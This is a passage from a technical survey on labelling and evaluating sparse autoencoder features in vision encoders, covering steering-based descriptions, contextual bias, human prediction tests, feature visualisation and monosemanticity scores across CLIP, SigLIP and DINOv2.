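As *CoSy* (2024) explains, MILAN trains two models on these descriptions. A captioning model estimates how probable a description is for a given set of images, and a small language model estimates how probable the description is in general. MILAN combines the two probabilities much as in the "zebra" example, so that it favours specific descriptions over ones that fit almost any neuron.

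In Oikarinen and Weng's test with known class names, MILAN scored 0.279, slightly below Network Dissection. They found that MILAN's descriptions were sometimes very accurate but often too generic or wrong. *DeViL* trained another captioner on the same annotations and scored only slightly higher than MILAN on text similarity (0.382 against 0.362).

General-purpose vision-language models made this special training unnecessary. A program can now show such a model a feature's top-activating images and ask what they have in common. The program marks where the feature is active by masking the inactive patches or colouring the active ones with a heatmap. Varma and colleagues labelled DINOv2's register features in a similar way.

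All these methods rely on correlational evidence. If a feature responds to branches and the images that activate it most strongly all show birds on branches, a model could describe the feature as detecting either birds or branches.

### Naming a feature by steering

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, replace the example images with an intervention. A vision-language model consists of a vision encoder connected to a language model. Ferrando and colleagues give the encoder a blank white image and add the feature's atom to the activation of every patch at one layer:

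x′ = x + αd.

The rest of the encoder runs as usual, and its output goes to the language model, which is prompted to describe, in one sentence, an element supposedly highlighted in the image. Since the image is blank, the added atom is the only source of visual content. Ferrando and colleagues chose the strength α using 500 validation features and got similar results with black images and random noise.

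They tested this on the encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. Gemma 3 uses a SigLIP encoder, which stayed frozen while the language model learned to use its output, whereas InternVL3's encoder and language model were trained together. The TopK SAEs have 8,192 atoms, 25 of which are active on each patch.

Ferrando and colleagues compared three kinds of evidence: the steered blank image, the five top-activating images, and the same five images with the atom added to their activations. To score a description, they generated images from it and measured how strongly those images activated the feature. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a generated image activates the feature more than a random ImageNet photograph does, so a useless description would score around 0.5.

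| Evidence | Gemma 3, middle layer | Gemma 3, later layer | InternVL3, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered blank image | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.655 |
| Top images with masks | 0.723 | 0.782 | 0.768 |
| Top images with heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.775 |
| Steered top images with masks | 0.788 | 0.810 | 0.823 |
| Steered top images with heatmaps | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.833 |

Steering a blank image is less accurate than showing example images, but combining the two gives the best AUROC in every column of the results table. The combination takes little more compute than the example images alone. In Gemma 3's later layer, however, descriptions from the steered blank image overlapped best with the places where the feature was active, so Ferrando and colleagues are not quite right that the combination is best on all their measures.

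Larger language models produced better descriptions from steering. With the same vision encoder, both AUROC and the average activation on generated pictures rose as Gemma 3's size increased from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. At least some features that a small model describes badly can therefore be described better by a larger one, so a poor label can result from the labelling model's limitations.

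A larger model can also describe things that are not in the image. Given the blank image with no feature added, the two smaller models correctly described a white space, but the 27-billion-parameter model described a stylised bird in flight. If steering with a feature yields "bird", it is therefore worth checking whether the model gives the same answer without steering.

Steering can also help identify reliable labels. Ferrando and colleagues found that descriptions from example images tended to score better when they were more similar to the descriptions from steering. This makes sense because the methods tend to make different errors. For example, a misleading background in the example images can't affect a steering description, which is based on a blank image.

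### Contextual bias

A label based on example images can name something that often accompanies a feature instead of what the feature represents, an error Ferrando and colleagues call contextual bias. For one feature, the description from example images was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering gave "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries".

This was measured on the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active regions. Gemma 3 sorted the descriptions into "background", "animal" and "other". The table shows how many background descriptions from steering became animal descriptions when the language model had example images.

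| Evidence | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Top images with heatmaps | 125 of 300 | 125 of 300 |
| Steered top images with heatmaps | 116 of 300 | 117 of 300 |
| Top images with masks | 23 of 300 | 19 of 300 |
| Steered top images with masks | 12 of 300 | 13 of 300 |

These counts do not measure how common the bias is in a whole dictionary, because Ferrando and colleagues picked features on which the methods disagreed. Comparing the rows is more informative. Adding steering to heatmaps removed only nine of Gemma 3's 125 errors, whereas hiding the inactive patches removed more than 100, because the model could no longer name what was in them.

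Yet heatmaps have a higher AUROC than masks in every comparison, possibly because AUROC does not penalize this error. A picture generated from "bird perched on a branch" also contains a branch, so it activates a branch feature and the wrong label still scores well. Someone choosing a labelling method by AUROC alone could therefore choose the one with more contextual bias. Measuring overlap with the active region avoids this problem, since the outline of a bird does not cover the branches.

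Overlap scores can favour the wrong label when a feature depends on something outside the region where it is active, as DINOv2's "Elsewhere" features do. For the one that depends on a rabbit, an overlap score would favour "grass", although "rabbit" would be closer to the truth. Some of the 125 animal labels could likewise be correct because their features depend on animals outside the active region. Removing the animals from the images and checking whether the features stay active would test this.

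### Language inside the scores

All the scores that Ferrando and colleagues used rely on a model that connects text with images:

- **Overlap.** SAM 2, a segmentation model, outlines whatever matches the description, and the score is the IoU between this outline and the patches where the feature is active.
- **CLIP similarity.** CLIP compares the description with the active regions of the top images.
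- **Generated images.** Stable Diffusion 3.5 draws pictures from the description. The encoder and SAE then measure the feature's activation on them, which gives both the AUROC and an average activation.

The autointerpretability score of Chiaburu and colleagues goes further and uses the same language model for writing descriptions and for testing them.

This makes the evaluation partly circular. The models that write and judge descriptions were trained on similar captioned images, so they probably use the same vocabulary and miss the same things. For example, a feature may respond to a weave pattern that captions rarely mention. The labelling model may call it "fabric", and the segmentation model may then outline every piece of cloth. The resulting low score would suggest that the feature is unclear, even if a person could recognise the pattern immediately. Conversely, if CLIP associates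 two things that often appear together, it may name the wrong one and then rate that label highly.

Controls can show how much of a score comes from the feature. Ferrando and colleagues repeated the steering procedure on 1,000 Gemma 3 features, replacing each feature's atom with either a random vector of the same length or an atom shuffled from another feature.

| Direction added | Overlap | AUROC | Average activation | CLIP similarity |
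|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature's own atom | 0.204 | 0.691 | 0.353 | 0.186 |
| Random vector | 0.149 | 0.439 | 0.008 | 0.179 |
| Shuffled atom | 0.138 | 0.448 | 0.008 | 0.161 |

Descriptions of the wrong direction have an AUROC no better than chance, so the prompt and the language model's general tendencies can't explain the AUROC of real descriptions. Average activation separates real from false descriptions even more clearly. The overlap score and CLIP similarity are much less sensitive, since a description produced from a random vector gets about 73 per cent of the overlap score and 96 per cent of the CLIP similarity of a real one. Small differences in CLIP similarity between labelling methods are therefore weak evidence of which labels are better.

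The generated-image test probably works best because it uses the encoder under study, rather than a language model, to determine whether the feature is active. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one because Stable Diffusion may be unable to draw what the description means.

Other controls test different steps in the naming process. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among patches, the average correlation in one of their settings fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions carry information about where features are active. Oikarinen and Weng used class names as known answers, and Bau and colleagues asked people to judge the labels. None of these controls rules out contextual bias. If a branch feature were labeled "bird", the label would still score higher than a random one, and people who see the same top images could make the same mistake.

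### Describing the body parts of insects

Automatic naming is most useful when the labels have a purpose beyond interpreting the encoder. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE features to describe the physical traits of species, which biologists otherwise record by hand.

Researchers trained a ReLU SAE on DINOv2 activations from BIOSCAN-5M, a collection of insect photographs. One of its features responds to wings and another to antennae. To find traits typical of a species, they counted how often each feature was strongly active in photographs of that species and divided by the total for all features. They kept a feature if this share was higher in the species than in its genus and exceeded a minimum in both.

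The program then draws a box around the region where the feature is active. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model, receives up to three of these boxed photographs and describes the part they have in common. DINOv2 and the SAE are used only to locate the regions, and all the words for the traits come from the vision-language model. The process produced about 80,000 descriptions for 19,000 images.

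Three experts rated samples of 30 descriptions on a five-point scale. The table shows their average ratings, adjusted for how strict each expert was.

| What the model received | One photograph | Three photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 3.00 | 3.15 |
| Photographs with boxes from SAE features | 3.84 | 3.91 |

The boxes clearly helped, but the comparison does not show how much the SAE contributed. Without boxes, the model listed traits of the whole animal, and describing a single part may be easier. A fairer baseline would use boxes drawn at random or by an ordinary part detector.

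A plausible description may also fail to capture what distinguishes a species. Pahuja and colleagues give the same description for two spiders from different genera: "Leg: Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented." The feature behind each description was more common in the species than in its genus, but the description leaves out whatever accounted for that difference. The vision-language model may have lacked the vocabulary to express it, or the feature may have tracked something other than the leg's appearance, such as its position in the photograph.

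Pahuja and colleagues also trained BioCLIP, a version of CLIP for organisms, on the descriptions. Its accuracy on a separate set of insect photographs rose from 34.8 to 39.9 per cent. Training on the same images with only species names gave 39.6 per cent, so the descriptions added 0.3 points.

### Searching for a feature by name

People often want to find the features that correspond to a word, and they can do this with a text search if every feature has a description. Ferrando and colleagues converted their feature descriptions into vectors with a sentence encoder and searched for concepts such as depth and perspective, which earlier researchers had considered unique to DINOv2. They found features in Gemma 3's SigLIP encoder that seem to represent both, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

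Such a search depends on accurate descriptions. For their map of the dictionary, Ferrando and colleagues chose the best of three descriptions for each feature, then dropped the features whose best description scored low. This left about 5,000 of 7,690 live features. A search restricted to these would miss the other third, and a branch feature mislabelled "bird" would come up in a search for birds.

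Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, searches for features that match a given word without describing the features first. The method was developed for SDXL-Turbo, a text-to-image model, and has not been tested on a vision encoder. SDXL-Turbo generates pictures for a word such as "horse", and SAM 3, a newer version of the segmentation model, outlines the horse in each one. Baker then computes each feature's share of the total activation inside these outlines and subtracts its share inside the outlines of other objects. A feature that accounts for 4 per cent of the activation on horses and 1 per cent on other objects scores 0.03.

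The program keeps the smallest number of top-scoring features that lets a linear classifier tell horse patches from the rest with 95 per cent of the accuracy it gets from the full dictionary. Several features can therefore share one word, which suits dictionaries that split a concept into parts.

Baker tested the selected features by removing objects from generated pictures. The score averages how often the object disappeared and how often other objects remained in pictures that should not change. The main comparison is with SAeUron, which finds features by repeatedly generating and classifying images.

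| How the strength of the edit was chosen | ESSI | SAeUron |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically, without generating images | 0.833 | 0.850 |
| By generating images at several strengths | 0.911 | 0.960 |

ESSI takes about 9,000 times less computation than SAeUron to select features, but only about eight times less for its better result once we include generating images to tune the edit. Two other selection methods that take little computation scored 0.830 with automatic strengths, so the choice of selection method made little difference there.

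Feature selection in ESSI needs only activations and outlines, so it could probably work on photographs passed through a vision encoder. The search still couldn't begin until SAM 3 recognised a word for the target, so the method would suit horses much better than an unnamed texture or a gradual change in lighting.

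## Can a visual feature be explained without words?

A person can understand a feature without a word for it. Someone might see the same kind of mottled plumage in twenty photographs and recognise it in the next, yet struggle to describe it. In the manual survey in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, a feature counted as semantic if its images shared a consistent concept, even one hard to put into a single word.

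People can also name a feature correctly and still predict its activations poorly. Chiaburu and colleagues asked 16 people to explain two SAE features from images and then predict their activations on new images. Most people correctly identified "branches" and "water", but their predictions correlated with the real activations at only 0.51 and 0.63 on average. A language model working from captions scored 0.66 and 0.88. The word "branches" doesn't specify, for example, whether twigs count or how much of the image the branches must fill.

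Predicting activations is therefore a more direct test of understanding than naming, and people can do it without using any words.

### Predicting activations from images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran such a test on the image classifier InceptionV1. Participants saw photographs that activate one channel most and least strongly, then chose which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. They were right 92 per cent of the time with the reference photographs and close to the chance level of 50 per cent without them. Experts did no better than lay people.

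Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the test easy by taking the new photographs from the two extremes of activation. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) applied the same kind of test to more networks and collected over 130,000 responses. Larger models and datasets did not make units more interpretable. Units that were active less often were no easier to interpret either, so sparsity alone may not make a feature clear.

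In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used a control to expose a flaw in the two-photograph test. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the feature. Accuracy should have dropped to 50 per cent, but it was 60.0 per cent for one network and 53.6 per cent for another, because people could still reject whichever new photograph resembled the least activating images. The first network had scored higher in the original test, 83 per cent against 80, but it scored lower than the second once these baselines were subtracted.

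Colin and colleagues therefore asked people where a feature is active. Participants studied nine strongly activating photographs with heatmaps, plus a synthetic image, and clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature. Let p be the share of pixels in the new photograph's heatmap with a lower value than the clicked pixel, and p_μ the share with a value below the average. The score is

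s = 0.5 p/p_μ if p < p_μ, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ) otherwise.

For example, if the average value is higher than 70 per cent of pixels and the clicked value is higher than 85 per cent, the score is 0.75.

Across six vision transformers, the median score for SAE features ranged from 0.71 to 0.86. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but in the example, random clicks would average only 0.40. People rarely click at random, though, and someone who always clicked on the main object could score well on many features without understanding them.

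In a separate task, participants described features in their own words, and CLIP scored the descriptions against the images. Encoders whose features people could locate also tended to have features that people described well, with a correlation of 0.84. However, this correlation is between averages for only six encoders, and Colin and colleagues show individual features that people could locate but not describe accurately. The encoders where people felt most confident were also not reliably the ones whose features they described best.

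### Images made to maximise a feature

Feature visualisation tries to avoid the contextual bias of example photographs by doing without photographs altogether. A program usually starts from random noise and keeps adjusting the pixels to make the feature more active:

maximise z_k(I) − R(I) over all images I.

Here z_k(I) is the activation of feature k on image I, and R(I) is a penalty for unnatural patterns. In principle, the image for a branch feature should contain a bird only if birds themselves increase the activation.

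The penalty is necessary because the images otherwise look like noise, but it makes the result depend partly on what researchers think an image should look like. The image also shows only what activates the feature most. A feature might respond at 70 per cent of its maximum to something else, and the image would not show it.

In Borowski and colleagues' InceptionV1 experiment, people who saw synthetic images chose correctly 82 per cent of the time, well above chance but ten points below the result with photographs. They were also less confident and took about 3.7 seconds longer. With only one reference image, accuracy was 65 per cent for synthetic images and 73 per cent for photographs.

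Synthetic images gave people no substantial advantage over simpler visualisations in judging what causes a unit's activation to change. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this by covering one of two squares in a photograph and asking people which cover would change the activation more.

*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) offers a possible reason. It found that, for units in InceptionV1's last layer, the network processes synthetic images along very different internal paths from natural ones for most of its depth. A synthetic image can therefore activate the right unit for reasons that have little to do with how photographs activate it.

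The method also tends to work less well in vision transformers, according to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) proposes a version for deeper networks and tests it with 191 people, who predicted which of two partly covered photographs would activate a unit more. In an earlier pilot that placed the covers differently, even the control group was right 83 per cent of the time, so a high score on this kind of test means little without a control group for comparison.

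Colin and colleagues used this version for the synthetic images in their clicking test. Participants always saw these images together with photographs and heatmaps, so the scores do not show whether the synthetic images helped.

### Turning an edited activation back into a picture

Gu and colleagues weaken or strengthen one feature in a real photograph's patch activations, using the formula given earlier. A decoder then turns the edited activations back into an image. The decoder comes from a representation autoencoder, a model trained to rebuild images from a vision encoder's patch vectors. Comparing the weakened and strengthened versions shows what the feature changes.

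The experiments used large versions of SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Each dictionary has 16,384 atoms for the 1,024-dimensional activations of the second-to-last layer. An edit affects only the patches that together hold at least 80 per cent of the feature's total activation. The edited patches then pass through the encoder's last layer and into the decoder.

Strengthening a feature can help clarify what it represents. Judging from its top-activating images, one bird feature seems to represent pale tail feathers, but the birds also have prominent tails, often in similar poses, and some are flying. When Gu and colleagues strengthened the feature, the tail became whiter, which suggests that the feature represents colour rather than pose or flight.

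To test whether such pictures explain features in general, they gave explanations to GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI language model that accepts images. The model had to choose which of two new photographs activates the feature more, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The two photographs were more similar overall than 99 per cent of random pairs, but one activated the feature less than 15 per cent as strongly as the other. For each dataset and encoder, they tested 1,000 features with five pairs each, leaving out features that were dead, very common or mostly active on the background.

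The table shows accuracy in per cent. NABirds and CUB cover bird species, and Cars covers car models. "Text" is a one-sentence description that the same language model wrote from the top-activating images. "Low" means images that barely activate the feature, and "edits" means the weakened and strengthened reconstructions.

| Dataset and encoder | Text | Top images | Top + edits | Top + low | Top + low + edits |
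|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
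| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Top-activating images beat the text in every row. The difference is less than a point on ImageNet and up to 5.9 points on birds and cars. Everyday words probably cover more of what the features respond to on ImageNet.

Adding low-activation images helps far more than adding edits. On the bird and car datasets, low-activation images raise accuracy by 3.9 to 6.9 points, and adding edits as well raises it by a further 1.1 to 1.8 points. The gains from edits are small given that each accuracy, measured on 5,000 pairs, has a standard error of at least 0.6 points, but they appear in all six of these rows. Some of the benefit of low-activation images could come from the elimination strategy that Colin and colleagues found in people. Closely matched pairs make elimination harder, but only a control with uninformative top images would measure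 how much harder.

On ImageNet with DINOv3, adding the edits to the top images lowers accuracy by 3.3 points, and adding them to both kinds of example lowers it by 0.7. Gu and colleagues note that ImageNet's broader categories make the right photograph easier to identify. That could explain a smaller benefit but not a loss, so the edits must sometimes have misled the judge. DINOv3's ImageNet dictionary also has a larger reconstruction error than its other three dictionaries, which may mean its atoms are less precise.

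### Is the sentence the bottleneck?

In the main test, the judge's text came only from top-activating images. Gu and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison on 200 NABirds features from DINOv3. The language model saw either the evidence itself or a one-sentence description based on it.

| Evidence | Description | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Top images | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| Top images and edits | 64.7% | 65.4% |
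| Top and low images | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 72.9% |

As the evidence became richer, the judge became more accurate with images than with a written sentence. Adding edits to the top and low images raised its accuracy by 3.5 points when it saw the images, but not when it read a sentence written from them. The smaller differences mean little, because a separate experiment on 200 features from the same dataset and encoder reached 70.6 per cent accuracy with top images alone.

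The instructions required a single concise sentence, so the result shows the limits of a short label rather than of language. A paragraph could describe the tail's colour, pattern and shape, and specify which of them the edit changed. The judge may also match pictures by general resemblance without working out what the feature is, which a written description does not allow.

These differences did not show up in two common scores for descriptions. Across the four kinds of evidence, CLIP similarity stayed between 0.202 and 0.204, and overlap with the active region stayed between 0.232 and 0.248. Researchers who relied on those scores would have concluded that the extra evidence did not help.

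Gu and colleagues remove the written explanation from the test, but the test still involves language. GPT-5.6-Terra learned from text, and the prompt tells it to infer a visual property, so it may put that property into words before choosing. The test doesn't show how well people would do with the same pictures. Its scores also can't be compared with the 92 per cent people scored on InceptionV1, because the photographs in that test came from opposite extremes and did not have to look alike.

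### Does the picture show the edit?

The reconstruction is useful only if it shows the change researchers made inside the encoder. Gu and colleagues checked this by passing each edited reconstruction through the encoder and SAE again. A feature they had strengthened should be more active than in a reconstruction without the edit.

For patch features, this happened in the intended direction only 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In the remaining cases, the picture showed the target feature changing the wrong way or not at all. The decoder may be unable to draw some changes, or may turn an unusual activation into something more ordinary. The SAE could also be at fault, if its atom does not match a property that can vary by itself.

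CLS features did better, at 87.0 per cent, although the decoder accepts only patch vectors. Gu and colleagues had to find patch features that affect the chosen CLS feature and edit those instead. They scored each patch feature k as

σ_k = Σ_p |z_pk (g_p · w_k)|,

where z_pk is its coefficient at patch p, w_k is its atom, and g_p is the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing that patch would raise the CLS feature fastest. A high score requires a patch feature to be active in the photograph and the CLS feature to be sensitive to it. The edit then moves the patches along a weighted sum of the highest-scoring atoms.

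A simpler edit moves every patch along its gradient. This has a much larger effect inside the encoder, but the effect is lost when the edit is decoded into an image. In one comparison of equal-sized edits, the gradient edit raised the CLS feature by 342.5 inside the encoder, but after decoding and re-encoding, the feature was 18.5 below its starting point. An edit built from 256 patch features raised it by 99.8 inside the encoder and by 33.9 after decoding and re-encoding.

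Some features are easy to understand from the changes they make to an image. Strengthening one CLS feature gave several different cars taller, brighter headlights, and strengthening another turned a bird's brown neck grey with black spots. Some of the patch features that contribute to CLS features are harder to explain this way. For the three CLS features that Gu and colleagues break down in most detail, the top-ranked patch feature was an "Elsewhere" feature like those in DINOv2, weaker on the bird than around it. Editing it alone changed the appearance of almost the entire picture, so a viewer would have little idea that it signals the presence of a bird.

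### Checking features against biology

In some fields, researchers can compare a feature with a measurement instead of a description. Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues did this with microscopy images of human cells in *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (2024). Their vision encoders learned by masked reconstruction, without text. The experimenters had switched off or partly silenced particular genes in many of the cells, so they knew what they had done to each sample even when they could not describe how the cells looked.

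The dictionary has 8,192 atoms, and a version of matching pursuit selects at most 100 of them for each image crop, five at a time. Before fitting the dictionary, Donhauser and colleagues rescaled the activations using images of untreated cells. This reduces the influence of ordinary variation, such as differences in cell-cycle stage, and leaves more atoms to represent the effects of the genes.

They measured how closely a feature follows a known label with a selectivity score,

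selectivity = P(active | label) − P(active | any other label).

A feature that is active in 30 per cent of the images of one cell type and 5 per cent of the others scores 0.25. A total of 455 features scored above 0.2 for at least one of 23 cell types, and 37 did so for at least one of 39 groups of related genes. Another 77 scores above 0.2 were for experimental batch labels, which reflect differences in laboratory conditions. The score can therefore be used to identify batch features that someone looking at the images might easily mistake for biology.

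Donhauser and colleagues also used CellProfiler, a program with 964 cell measurements that experts designed by hand. For each silenced gene, they compared the most selective dictionary feature with the most selective CellProfiler measurement. The dictionary features were nearly as selective, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.71, so largely the same genes were easy or hard to detect with both methods. The correlation does not show that any one feature matches a particular measurement, such as cell area.

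The most detailed check concerns a feature linked to genes for adherens junctions, which hold neighbouring cells together. Without these junctions, cells become small, round and isolated, but some cells escape the treatment and look normal. An expert classified 124 cells in five images, and the feature's heatmap matched the expert's classification for 120 of them. It was dark on 27 of the 31 normal-looking cells and bright for all 93 affected ones. The brightest areas formed rings around the affected cells, and Donhauser and colleagues suggest that the feature represents the absence of actin, a structural protein that should be there.

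This agreement comes from one feature, chosen because its biology is easy to see, and from a handful of images. The wider comparisons can confirm a feature only if biologists already have a label or measurement for it, a limit that also affects fixed vocabularies. A feature for an unknown effect would match nothing and could be mistaken for noise. The dictionary also lost a substantial part of the information needed to distinguish subtle genetic changes. Donhauser and colleagues could not tell whether the dictionary method, the size of the encoder or a non-linear representation caused the loss.

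Researchers can run similar checks on ordinary photographs when they can control the relevant property. For example, some grouped DINOv2's depth features by their responses to blurring and warping.

### The cost of doing without words

People can't search unnamed features by typing a query, but they can search with a picture, as in the interface of Stevens and colleagues. This works for finding a blue wing feature. To find every feature related to shadows, though, they would need photographs of many kinds of shadow and would still have to decide which of the active features are relevant.

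Counting features is just as difficult. Donhauser and colleagues could count features for cell types because every image came with a label. Without labels, someone has to settle on texture as a category, then inspect and sort the features, before making a statement such as "this encoder has 40 features for texture". A written report also can't show nine photographs and two reconstructions for each of 16,384 features.

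Testing features with people costs less than one might expect. Colin and colleagues analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people, each paid $2.95. At that rate, collecting three responses for each of 32,000 features would take roughly 2,700 people and $8,000 in payments. The results would show which features people can follow, but not what any of those features respond to.

Numerical scores have the same drawback. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes such a score and recommends validating these measures against large human experiments so that researchers can apply them to whole networks. But different scores don't always agree. In the dictionaries that Chiaburu and colleagues tested, the monosemanticity score, which compares a feature's images with one another, was not clearly related to the autointerpretability score,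 which depends on descriptions.

Researchers can therefore use short labels to search a large dictionary, then check the features they find with images and prediction tests. On birds and cars, GPT-5.6-Terra picked the right photograph only 59 to 63 per cent of the time using one-sentence descriptions. Labels of that quality may narrow a search to features about tails, but researchers would still need the pictures to find the one for white feathers.

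## Are features harder to interpret when the encoder never saw text?

Training on captions might make an encoder's features easier to interpret by pushing the encoder towards categories that people have words for. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, so if a news photograph and a cartoon of a car crash have similar captions, training favors representing what the two pictures share. DINOv2 trains without captions, so its features might correspond to visual patterns that mean little to people.

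Images alone may be enough for an encoder to learn clear features, because members of a category often look alike. DINOv2 has features for whales and woodwind instruments even though its training included no category names. On this view, a text-free encoder's features are as clear as CLIP's but harder for people to name.

Comparing tests where people describe features in words with tests where they only compare images can help separate these possibilities. If captions make the features clearer, text-trained encoders should do better on both kinds of test, but if captions only make features easier to name, the advantage should disappear when people only compare images.

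### "Brazil" and "accident"

Stevens and colleagues compared CLIP and DINOv2 features. One CLIP feature is active on the cityscape of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest counterpart they found in their DINOv2 dictionary was also active on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps.

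Another CLIP feature is active on crashed cars, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. The closest DINOv2 feature is not active on some of these pictures, and the images that activate it most do not show crashes. Stevens and colleagues conclude that language supervision leads to abstract concepts that hold across visual styles, and that DINOv2 lacks them.

People selected these few examples by hand, and both searches started from a CLIP feature. Starting from a DINOv2 feature, such as the one for the shadows of dogs, might have made CLIP look deficient. A DINOv2 dictionary fitted with another seed might contain a "Brazil" feature. The encoders also differ in their training images, as well as in whether they were trained with captions.

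The comparison is also more about what the encoders represent than about how clear their features are. Stevens and colleagues report that DINOv2 has features for particular visual aspects of accidents, such as crumpled metal. People can recognise crumpled metal as easily as they recognise an accident, so a less abstract feature isn't necessarily harder to interpret.

### The monosemanticity score

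A more systematic test needs a number for each feature. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a monosemanticity score that uses no words. A separate image encoder acts as the judge and turns every image in a large collection into a vector. Let s_nm be the cosine similarity of the vectors for images n and m, and let a_n be the feature's activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is an average similarity in which pairs that both activate the feature count most:

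MS = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m, with both sums over all pairs of different images.

Suppose a feature's rescaled activations on three photographs are 1, 0.8 and 0.1. The first two photographs have a similarity of 0.9, and the third has a similarity of 0.1 with each of them. The three pairs get weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, so the score is (0.72 + 0.01 + 0.008) / 0.98, or about 0.75.

The formula printed in Pach and colleagues' paper divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. They can't have used it to get their results, because a feature active on 1 per cent of images could then score at most about 0.0001, and their best SAE features score 1.00.

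To check the score against human judgment, 71 people were recruited to answer 1,000 questions. Each question showed the 16 top-activating images for each of two features or neurons and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people answered each question, and the majority agreed with the score 79.0 per cent of the time. Agreement was 55.7 per cent when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5 per cent when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. (An appendix table gives 100 per cent for the latter group.) Overall agreement was almost the same whether DINOv2 or CLIP was the judge.

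The choice of judge changes the scores. The table gives average scores for the last layer of each encoder, using SAEs with four atoms per dimension and a nested dictionary.

| What the judge scored | DINOv2 as judge | CLIP as judge |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's neurons | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| CLIP's SAE features | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP's neurons | (no score) | 0.48 |
| SigLIP's SAE features | (no score) | 0.62 |

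Neurons are active to some degree on nearly every image, so their scores should be close to the average similarity of two random images. That average appears to be about 0.01 in DINOv2's embedding space and 0.48 in CLIP's. A score of 0.5 would therefore be excellent when measured with DINOv2 but close to the baseline when measured with CLIP.

Scores also vary with sparsity. In one series of SAEs, the average score with DINOv2 as the judge fell from 0.37 with one active feature per image to 0.07 with 50, while the variance explained rose from 31 to 75 per cent. A comparison between encoders would need the same judge and similar sparsity.

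Pach and colleagues studied only CLIP and SigLIP, which both learned from captions. Their human study supports the score for encoders trained with text, but it did not test whether people would find DINOv2's features less coherent.

### A gap that disappeared

The choice of judge can easily create an apparent difference between encoders, as it did with VideoMAE and DINOv2 in the section on video. Dokme and Vishwanath first scored each encoder's features using that encoder's own vectors. VideoMAE scored about 0.97, and DINOv2 scored between 0.32 and 0.37, depending on the type of SAE. When they used CLIP as the judge for both, every score was between 0.67 and 0.68.

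VideoMAE's vectors may all point in similar directions. If two random clips have a similarity of 0.96 in VideoMAE's embedding space, a score of 0.97 is hardly better than chance. Dokme and Vishwanath conclude that scores computed in an encoder's own space can be used to rank SAEs for that encoder but not to rank encoders.

Neither VideoMAE nor DINOv2 learned from text, so this is a warning about method and doesn't test the effect of captions. CLIP isn't a neutral measure either, as Dokme and Vishwanath acknowledge. Its training pulls together images with similar captions. Suppose one feature responds to ripples in sand, cloth and water, and another to crashes of every kind. People may find both coherent, but CLIP will probably rate the crash pictures as more similar because their captions share more words. Using CLIP to compare a text-trained encoder with a text-free one could therefore favour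 the text-trained one.

Researchers could address this problem by reporting results with several judges, including at least one trained without text. They could also subtract the average similarity of random images, so that a score of zero means the same thing in every embedding space.

### DINOv2 against SigLIP

Chiaburu and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far, using their caption-based autointerpretability score, which depends on words at every step. LLaVA, a vision-language model, writes the captions. The language model Gemma then writes an explanation of each feature based on five top-activating images and tests it on ten others, five that strongly activate the feature and five chosen at random.

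They scored 200 features per dictionary, chosen for high average activation. The photographs came from the CUB bird collection, the Caltech-101 object collection, and 100 classes of ImageNet. Besides DINOv2 and SigLIP, they tested an ordinary vision transformer (ViT). The table shows average scores.

| SAE | Photographs | DINOv2 | SigLIP | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Birds | 0.349 | 0.352 | 0.162 |
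| ReLU with L1 | ImageNet | 0.280 | 0.355 | 0.211 |
| ReLU with L1 | Caltech | 0.205 | 0.252 | 0.151 |
| TopK | Birds | 0.162 | 0.146 | 0.023 |
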